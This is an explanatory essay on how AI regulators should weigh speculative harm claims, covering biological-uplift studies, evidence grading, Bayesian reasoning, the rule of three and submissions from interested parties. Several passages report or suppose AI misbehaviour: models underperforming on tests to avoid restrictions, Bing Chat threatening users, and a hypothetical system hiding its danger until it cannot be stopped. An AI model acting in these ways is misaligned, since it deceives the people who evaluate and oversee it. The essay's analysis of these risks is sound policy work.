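# How AI regulators should weigh speculative harm claims when direct evidence is thin

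## What makes a claim of harm speculative, and what can count as evidence for it?

Agencies that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide what to do about harms that have not happened. One claim they face is that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will help people without scientific training make a biological weapon. No such attack is on record. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, recounts that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out the possibility. An agency assessing this claim has to rely mostly on indirect material: tests of the models, laboratory trials, expert opinion, comparisons with older technologies, and submissions from companies and campaigners, who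 usually have a stake in the answer.

### From a capable model to a harm

The weapon claim combines several smaller claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaking such a risk down into how many people would try, how often they would try, how likely each step of an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

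The model must have the relevant biological knowledge, and the evidence for this is strong. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one 2025 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A novice must then be able to get that knowledge out of the model, which also looks feasible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

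The next step is bench work, where a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant gain for novices using LLMs. The reason is disputed. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills anyway. Novices also need equipment and regulated materials, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle those still are.

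Someone must also want to carry out an attack, and there is little public evidence about this link in the chain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's models for research that could support weapons development. They were working scientists, most of them on state-supported programmes, so the cases are weak evidence about novices, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. No cases show how much damage a successful AI-assisted attack would do, which is the last link. Because the probabilities along the chain multiply, the overall probability of harm remains uncertain even if a claimant proves the first link.

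A *speculative harm claim* is a claim that a technology will or may cause a harm that nobody has yet observed, or not at the scale claimed. Calling a claim speculative describes the state of the evidence and does not imply that it is true or false. Such a claim lacks *direct evidence*, meaning observed cases of the harm or experiments that measure it. For biological weapons, the law prevents much of this experimental work. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic study could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. These trials give direct evidence about laboratory skill but only indirect evidence about weapons.

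Two further terms define what an agency should estimate. *Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A chatbot that recites a textbook adds little if the textbook is in the library, which is why Murray and colleagues have analysts estimate the risk without AI before estimating it with AI. For a single task, the corresponding quantity is *uplift*, which is how much more successful a person is with AI access than the same person would be without it. The *base rate* is how often an event happens in a relevant class of past cases. The base rate for biological attacks is very low, but this is reassuring only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones.

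### Unobserved, unmeasured and unexplained

People use "speculative" for three different defects, and an agency that confuses them will ask for the wrong remedy. Nobody has observed the harm described in the weapon claim, but its mechanism is specified well enough to list the steps and test some of them.

Some AI harms are known to be happening but are poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but say that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is limited. Cyberattacks are even harder to measure, since a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection. These harms should not be called speculative just because statistics on how common and severe they are are missing. To measure them, an agency needs incident reporting and better attribution.

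Other claims come with little or no mechanism. Some researchers suggest that as people rely on AI for their decisions, losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they cross some threshold and disrupt society. Bengio and colleagues call this highly speculative and note that methods for detecting such effects are lacking. The claim cannot be tested until someone specifies where the threshold lies and what would happen on the way to it, so the sensible response is to ask the claimant for those missing steps. A missing mechanism matters much less once the harm itself is visible. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands, years before germ theory explained why it worked.

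### A ranking of the evidence

An agency can have seven main kinds of evidence, listed below by how directly they bear on the harm, starting with the most direct.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | The harm occurs in the world | Whether AI caused it, how common it is, whether worse will follow |
| Experiment | AI access changes how people or systems perform | Whether the result holds for other users, settings and newer models |
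| Capability test | The model can produce the answers or actions in question | Whether anyone could use them to do harm, or would |
| Causal mechanism | The harm is possible, and by which steps | How probable each step is |
| Expert estimate | What informed people believe, as a usable number | Whether their beliefs are accurate |
| Analogy | How comparable cases went, and a rough base rate | Whether the cases are alike in the respects that matter |
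| Testimony | Facts that only the witness holds | What the witness has left out |

The gap between the second and third rows causes the most trouble in AI. Developers publish many capability tests because they are cheap and quick, but the results don't reliably measure danger. In the two biology studies, models helped novices a great deal on computer tasks, but Hong and colleagues could not detect a significant benefit in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evaluation gap". Test scores can be too high because the questions leaked into the model's training data or because multiple-choice formats reward shortcuts. They can also be too low, since some models recognise that they are being tested and have underperformed in experiments when a high score would have led to restrictions.

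A causal mechanism should rank above an expert's number because an agency can inspect each step of the mechanism for weaknesses, which it cannot do with a bare "5%". *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) ranks evidence differently. Its levels, borrowed from medicine, start with syntheses of many studies, followed by controlled experiments, statistical correlations, individual cases and expert judgement. It gives no level to causal reasoning, analogy or witness testimony. Leaving out causal reasoning is awkward for AI, where the case for the gravest risks rests heavily on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), written for people who must argue that a system is safe, instead sorts evidence into seven categories by the kind of argument it supports, including mechanistic and expert-derived evidence.

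A single document can also belong in more than one row. Anthropic's account of the five biology cases reports observed conduct, which would put it near the top. But it is also the testimony of a company with an interest in how governments see its safeguards, and outsiders cannot examine the underlying conversations. The agency has to grade both the observation and how it was reported.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

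Medicine has a settled procedure for grading evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An international group of clinicians and methodologists developed it, and the World Health Organization and many others use it to write guidelines. For each outcome, reviewers rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for flaws in the studies' design, conflicting results, data too sparse to be precise, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and *indirectness*, which means that the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would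 have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Under these rules, the trial by Hong and colleagues would start as high-certainty evidence on the weapon claim. It would lose a level for indirectness, because the participants worked on a harmless stand-in with models from mid-2025, and probably another for imprecision, because only nine of 153 people completed the core workflow. That would leave it at low certainty, which in GRADE means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that there is no effect.

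GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. The strength also depends on benefits, harms, costs and patients' values, so a panel may make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, for instance when a condition is life-threatening. People arguing about AI regulation regularly conflate the two, as if knowing that the evidence is weak were enough to decide what an agency should do.

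An equivalent of GRADE for AI would be hard to build for several reasons. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, but a trial of a language model may describe a product that its maker has already replaced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found no common standards for measuring how AI augments human capabilities. There is also no one with the standing to certify the results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, found that rulemaking is complicated in part by the lack of a single body able to form an expert consensus.

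The nearest attempt so far concerns loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human direction and people cannot readily regain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the authors separately judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the full scope of the property, and whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. One failing grade made a study "speculative". Mostly cautionary grades made it "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the finding was negative. Mostly good grades would have earned "highly plausible" or its opposite.

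Uuk and colleagues reached an overall verdict of "weakly plausible". This grades the evidence rather than estimating a probability, so an agency would be wrong to read it as "unlikely". No study scored highly on how well its results would carry over to the real world, and they suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties responsibly could, because a realistic test would itself be hazardous. Their scheme is also less stable than GRADE. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, ranges from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strict the scoring is. Uuk and colleagues ask regulators to adjust their expectations for risks with complicated causal structures, because such risks will always look less mature on paper. This is partly reasonable, but if regulators relax the standard for difficult risks,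 every claimant will have a reason to describe a risk as difficult.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Acting early risks a *false alarm*, which is action against a harm that would not have come, and waiting risks a *missed harm*, which is a failure to act against one that does. With the same evidence, an agency can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. People disagree about how much evidence should be enough, and the answer depends largely on how serious each error would be.

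Anthropic had to make such a choice over its biology cases. It could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since work on a vaccine and work on a weapon can look the same from outside. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have had severe consequences. This caution may well have shut out some virologists doing legitimate research.

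The dilemma is more serious for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues treat it as documented that AI has been used in fraud, intimate-image abuse and real cyberattacks, and that its unreliable output has caused harm, such as medical misdiagnoses and fabricated legal citations. They are uncertain about AI's contribution to biological and chemical weapons, about loss of control, and about large effects on employment. Early employment data showed no overall change, but some fall in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Manipulation lies in between. In experiments, AI-generated text can shift people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but its use for manipulation outside experiments was not yet widespread.

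These placements go out of date. The review covers evidence published before December 2025. It found that systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but reported that the length of task AI agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models.

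### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

A ranking puts evidence in order but does not tell an agency how much to change its mind. Bayes' rule does. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

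Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency assigns a 10% probability to the claim that a new model gives novices substantial uplift in the laboratory. The model then passes a written virology test. The agency estimates that a model with real uplift would pass 90% of the time and a model without it 60% of the time, since many models can answer questions about theory but don't help at the bench. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the probability rises only from 10% to about 14%.

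A small laboratory trial can shift the probability that the uplift is real much more when it finds a clear gain than when it does not. Before the trial, that probability is 14%, or odds of 1:6. A trial of this size would find a clear gain 50% of the time if the uplift is real, and 5% of the time by chance if it is not. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds by 10, to 10:6, and raises the probability to about 63%. Finding no clear gain multiplies the odds by 50/95, or about 0.53, and lowers the probability only to 8%.

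Under the same rule, if a company would declare its model safe whether or not it was, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. An agency can multiply ratios together, as in the example, only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. Ten submissions that all rest on the same trial should change the agency's estimate about as much as the trial alone would.

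## What does it show that the harm has not happened yet?

The absence of harm so far is also evidence, but its weight depends on what the harm claim predicted. People often cite it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote their letter among several similar appeals and warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. A common reply to such appeals is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but neither the appeal nor the reply is always right.

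### When silence counts against a claim

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses Bayes' rule to test the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and finds it false in many ordinary cases. If bears usually leave tracks in snow, then finding no tracks around a cabin lowers the probability that a bear has visited. This holds only if tracks are more probable with a bear than without one and somebody has looked for them. If nobody has checked patients for a drug's side effects, a lack of reports is about as probable for a harmful drug as for a safe one, so it barely changes the probability that the drug is harmful.

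How far the probability should fall depends on how likely the missing evidence was to be seen if the claim were true. A post on the forum LessWrong, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, expresses this mathematically. For evidence of a given strength, its absence matters less when there was less chance of seeing it if the claim were true, and the effect of its absence approaches zero as that chance does.

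Suppose one group claims that AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, while another puts the chance at 0.1%. Three years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that outcome was 0.99³, or 97.0%, under the first claim and 0.999³, or 99.7%, under the second. The likelihood ratio is 97.0/99.7, or about 0.97. An agency that began with even odds between the two claims would lower its probability that the first is true from 50% to 49.3%. It would take about 77 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds.

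Suppose someone claims that AI will cause a small but recognisable incident about once a month, or an average of 36 over three years. If the incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none in that time is e⁻³⁶, which is less than one in a quadrillion. Three years with no recorded incidents would therefore refute the claim, provided that somebody would have noticed and recorded them. If only one in ten is recorded, we would expect 3.6 records, and the probability of having none is 2.7%, so an empty record is still strong evidence against the claim. If only one in a hundred is recorded, that probability is about 70%, and an empty record is only weak evidence against the claim.

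People who warn of a rare catastrophe often describe smaller events that would lead up to it. An agency can check for those events long before it could learn anything from the absence of the catastrophe. It helps if the claimant gives numbers. Murray and colleagues note that a predicted tenfold increase in damage is easy to compare with yearly harm estimates, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

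### The rule of three

Medical statistics has a quick way to estimate how high a risk could be when no harm has been observed. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

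If each trial carries a risk *p*, the probability that the event does not occur in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For small *p*, this probability is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

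The bound is a worst case, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that doctors had given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the older agent was known to cause such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors have reason to expect the new agent to resemble the old one, and include that in the calculation, the bound drops to 0.11%. An agency assessing a new kind of AI system seldom has such good data on a predecessor.

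Three years without the harm establish very little by themselves. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the annual probability of harm. Counting conversations instead of years does not solve the problem. If people hold 3 billion conversations with chatbots and no catastrophe follows, the upper bound is one catastrophe per billion conversations. At that rate, three would be expected in the next 3 billion. Most conversations are not relevant trials anyway, because nobody in them is trying to do harm. The agency would need to count serious attempts, and it usually doesn't know how many there have been.

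### When the risk changes during the count

The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. This is rarely true in AI, since developers release new models every few months and people give them more work with less supervision. Suppose an agency has counted 36 months without an incident, but the current model is two months old. If the agency counts all 36 months, the rule gives an upper bound on the risk of about 8% a month. If the older models' record is irrelevant to the current one, only two months count, and the bound is 78%. The right bound is probably in between, because successive models have a lot in common. But when capabilities are rising, including the early months will make the latest model look safer than the evidence warrants.

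The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a risk of up to 28% per launch. The tenth launch also took place in different conditions, on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle flight.

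Several earlier flights had damaged the booster seals, the part whose failure later destroyed Challenger. NASA and its contractor came to treat this damage as acceptable, partly because each shuttle had returned safely. An agency that counted only lost shuttles would have missed the most useful evidence available.

### Other reasons for a quiet record

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any study that found no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? The rule of three addresses only the second question, and for AI the first is often harder to answer.

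Developers hold much of the evidence and largely choose what to publish. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that when Anthropic described five cases of potential biological misuse in September 2026, it said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of this kind. Yet Anthropic had been disrupting the activity its report covered since December 2025. Anyone who checked the public record in August 2026 would have found no such disclosure and might have concluded that nobody was attempting such misuse. No US law required Anthropic to publish (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic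 report*), so other developers' silence is hard to interpret.

Public incident databases fill only some of this gap because they rely heavily on press reports. The OECD, for example, builds its AI incident monitor from news articles. Such a database will miss harms that victims keep private or that journalists do not find newsworthy, and its count can rise or fall with press interest. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show why coverage matters. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary there must be rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches the databases, so an agency cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

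Some harms are recorded without any mention of AI. A fraud victim, for example, may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the message. Other harms are hard to see in any single case. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who argued that there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. They note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but that such models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Finding few hostile statements is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks these subtler biases.

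### Near misses and reported attempts

Near misses and failed attempts are usually more common than disasters, so an agency can learn from them sooner, but they are also more ambiguous. If a safeguard prevented the harm and would reliably do so again, the incident is evidence both that the threat is real and that the protection works. An incident in which luck prevented the harm, as with the shuttle's damaged seals, should worry an agency almost as much as the harm itself.

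Anthropic's disclosure supports some parts of the harm claim better than others. It is fairly direct evidence that scientists with links to states seek help from leading models with research that could also serve weapons development, and that some evade access controls to get it. But Anthropic states in its report that the cases do not show that biological threats enabled by its models are imminent, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

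The evidence that any of this work belonged to a weapons programme is much weaker. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to such a programme. The pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Some researchers disguised their location or used intermediaries. People in a secret programme might do that, but so might ordinary scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The likelihood ratio for this behaviour is therefore probably above 1, but not by much.

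The five cases also don't show how common such attempts are. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical. A separate review that Gounder describes is more useful because it covered a defined group over a fixed 30-day period. It found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic did not say how many were not.

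The five blocked cases also do not show that attempts rarely succeed, because a blocked attempt may not have failed. In one case, Gounder writes, the group took its refused request to a different model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. Even five failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. But that calculation does not apply here, because a company can report only the attempts it detects.

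These limits are easily lost when others report the disclosure. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, reported that it had added to calls for Washington to halt AI's rapid advance. The article also described the disclosure as an admission that "threat actors" had used the models to try to develop bioweapons, which goes beyond what Anthropic concluded.

### Claims that no quiet period could count against

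The opposite danger is that a claimant can explain away any period without harm, however long. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally probable whether or not a bear has visited, so it is not evidence either way. Some arguments about AI have this form. If a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could stop it, then years of good behaviour are about as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one.

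A claim that an AI system is hiding how dangerous it is may be true even if no harm has been observed. But if the absence of harm does not count against the claim, it cannot count in its favour either, so a claimant is wrong to cite it as proof of how well the system is hiding. The agency should leave its estimate of the claim's probability unchanged and ask for another kind of evidence, such as experiments designed to reveal concealment. If the claimant cannot name any observation that would lower that probability, the agency cannot test the claim.

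A claim can also gradually become impossible to refute, if the claimant moves the date each time a prediction fails. An agency can guard against this by asking at the start which incidents the claimant expects, how many, by when, and where they would be recorded. It should ask the same of a company that calls its model safe, because that claim is just as hard to refute if the company treats months without incidents as proof that the model is harmless and blocked attempts as proof that its safeguards work.

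## How far should a regulator believe submissions from interested parties?

Much of the evidence an agency receives about AI comes from *interested parties*, meaning people or organizations that supply it with information and stand to gain or lose by its decision. They include AI developers, their customers and rivals, campaign groups, and researchers whose funding depends on the subject. An interested party may still be right, and a developer is often the only source of facts about its own models. The agency has to judge how likely the party would have been to make the same statement if it were false.

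### How a consultation works and who answers

In the United States, the main formal channel for submissions is *notice and comment*. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. Courts long treated this duty as part of checking that a rule was not arbitrary. Levin (2025) points out that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began treating it as a procedural duty to consider and respond to significant comments. Agencies can also invite comments before any rule exists by publishing requests for information. Nobody normally cross-examines the commenters in either process.

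An agency does not choose who comments on its proposals. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, observe that industry voices dominate most US rulemakings and that many draw no participation from citizens or public interest groups. Most comments from individuals come through organised campaigns, and *Public Pressure*, a study of such campaigns, found that they concentrate on a small portion of policies. According to Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups send enormous comments that seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

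Interested parties also reach officials outside this process. Some lobby before an agency has proposed anything, when they may still be able to keep an issue off its agenda. Others ask for meetings with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft rules. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, studied these meetings. Its summary, *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, reports that 65% of participants represented regulated industry and 12% represented public interest groups, and that rules discussed in meetings were 29% more likely to change. The meetings may not have caused the changes, since lobbyists have most reason to ask for a meeting when a rule is still open to change.

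### When nobody can check what a firm says

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a listener can learn from such statements. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Their aims differ somewhat, and the receiver knows how they differ.

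Suppose a firm knows how dangerous its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agency considers every value equally likely. The agency wants rules whose strictness matches the danger, while the firm wants rules 0.1 less strict.

The firm cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the agency believed exact reports, a firm with a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5, and the agency would expect this and stop believing them. But the firm can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the agency sets a strictness of 0.35, the average of the values between 0 and 0.7. If it says "above", the agency sets 0.85. A firm with a danger of 0.75 would like a strictness of 0.65, and it tells the truth because 0.85 is closer to 0.65 than 0.35 is.

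*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Sobel (2007), shows that the largest possible number of distinct messages falls as the conflict of interest grows, so the firm can convey less. In this example, a firm that wanted rules 0.02 less strict than the agency did could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, while one that wanted them 0.25 less strict could not distinguish any. Even when the conflict is small, the agency may learn nothing. If it ignores all messages, the firm has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages are uninformative, the agency is right to ignore them.

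According to Sobel, cheap talk can carry information only if what the sender wants depends on the truth and the sender and receiver have some interests in common. An agency therefore learns nothing from a company that would declare its model safe whether or not it was, as in the earlier example. But if the company would have to pay for a disaster, it wants stricter precautions when the danger is greater, so its statements can be informative. This is one reason for an agency to find out who would pay if a company's assurance turned out to be wrong.

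Sobel also covers versions of the model in which lying carries a small penalty, or in which some senders always tell the truth. In the standard cases, even a tiny penalty or a tiny share of truthful senders rules out the uninformative outcomes and leaves the most informative one. An agency could penalise false factual statements, although this would not help with opinions and forecasts.

### When an agency can check the facts

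An agency can learn much more from evidence it can verify. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test and can publish a result the agency can check. The developer with the best result publishes it. The agency then infers that the silent developers did worse on average, which gives the developer with the next best result a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result gains nothing by publishing, so the agency can infer that a developer that stays silent has the worst result.

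Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a regulator may not need competition between interested parties to bring out all the relevant facts if it is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. Such a regulator knows what a party could have shown and assumes the worst about anything missing. Competition generally doesn't make up for a lack of this knowledge or scepticism. It helps most when the parties' interests are sharply opposed, because one side will then want to reveal what the other would like to hide.

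Several of these conditions fail for AI. A firm that wants lenient treatment needs to prove that its model is no more dangerous than it says. Capability tests mostly prove that a model can do at least a certain amount, not that it can do no more. A low score proves less, since tests can understate what a model can do. In Sobel's version of this case, the sender can prove only facts that hurt its own side, and being able to prove them creates no new informative outcomes.

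The agency also does not know which tests a developer has run. It can treat silence as an admission only if it knows the developer has something to disclose, and a firm that never ran a test looks the same from outside as one that withheld the result. Casper and colleagues note that code, models and methods for most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and that developers have since become more selective about what they reveal.

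A regulator cannot rely on opposed interests to bring out the facts if one side has none. A campaign group may badly want to expose a flaw in an unreleased model, but it usually cannot examine the model. Rival developers have the expertise but not the access, and they may all prefer that agencies see little of anyone's internal testing. Adding more parties can also leave the regulator worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because each party may disclose less when others are also informed.

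### The same warning from two firms

The agency can still learn from a statement it cannot check if it considers what the speaker gains by making it. Suppose the agency gives some harm a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9, and a developer then warns that the harm is real.

A developer is unlikely to warn of a harm without good reason if the warning would delay a profitable product. If the developer would warn with probability 0.4 when the harm is real and 0.05 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8. The warning then raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 8:9, and the probability from 10% to 47%.

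If the developer also gains from warning, perhaps because the resulting rules would burden its rivals, it would often warn even if the harm were not real, say with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, and the probability that the harm is real rises only to 13%. The developer may be sincere in this case too, but the agency would quite probably have heard the warning anyway.

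An agency often cannot tell which kind of firm it is dealing with. If it considers the two equally likely, the average probability of a warning when there is no harm is 0.175. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.3, and the agency should put the probability of harm at 20%. This is well below 30%, the midpoint between the results for the two kinds of firm, because the warning also raises the probability that the firm is the kind that gains from warning from 50% to 78%.

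The same reasoning applies to campaign groups. A group that raises money by warning about AI has an incentive to find danger, so the agency should take particular notice if the group concludes that a model is safe. Employees, researchers and officials have less obvious incentives, which include reputation, friendships and future jobs as well as money.

### Whose comments change the rules?

Studies of US rulemaking disagree about how much influence interested parties have. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on final rules. Business influence also grew as the share of comments from business rose. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a bias towards business.

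Comments could shape a rule because they are persuasive or because they contain too much technical detail for anyone else to follow. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called the second possibility *information capture*. Well-resourced participants gain an advantage, even without making false statements, by submitting more technical material than others have the time or expertise to answer. The agency must still deal with all of it.

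Wagner's later research is more favorable to agencies. Wagner (2025) studied 125 rules and found that deliberation was extensive and influenced the results, although agencies varied considerably in how they conducted it. Agencies took attentive participants seriously, which is evidence that consultation is more than a formality, but this helps only the people who take part.

*Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love's 2026 article in the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, compares the text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 with the comments that agencies cited. About two-thirds of these citations came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to protect a rule in court. This counts against treating a long reply to a company as evidence of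 the company's influence. But a comment can succeed without changing the rule if its author wanted the agency to keep the draft as it was.

The type of request also affects whether agencies make changes. *When Will They Listen* examined 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 major rules and found that agencies made changes on 42% of them. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. Agencies gave legal objections the most detailed answers but rarely changed their policy in response. The Yackees' results suggest that the process often produces a bias towards regulated companies, but the findings in *When Will They Listen* make it hard to accept that it "invariably" does, as The Regulatory Review's opinion piece *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*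 claims.

Mass comments seem to have little measurable influence. In one AI consultation, two commenters sent almost identical letters about copyright, one as an artist in the animation industry and the other as a small business owner. Both called themselves "an everyday American" and said that AI companies had taken their work without consent. Thousands of copies of a letter can show an agency that many people care about an issue, but they add little evidence for a factual claim beyond the first copy. Comments from coalitions may have more influence. The Niskanen Center interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* covers work by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies are especially likely to change rules when the comments come from coalitions of diverse organisations. Such a coalition is harder to explain by a single shared interest.

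### What commenters on AI cite

The most detailed study of AI consultations is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington completed in November 2026. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets, or official consultation files, across 10 federal agencies. They removed comments under two pages long (mostly from individuals), near-duplicates and attachments, which left 2,664 comments. They then used language models to extract every source the comments cited and to help classify those sources by type.

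Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies overwhelmed agencies with technical evidence. Universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

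Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did, though they often represent the same businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments while their associations supply the legal ones. If they are right, a company's own comment contains only part of the evidence that the agency receives on its behalf.

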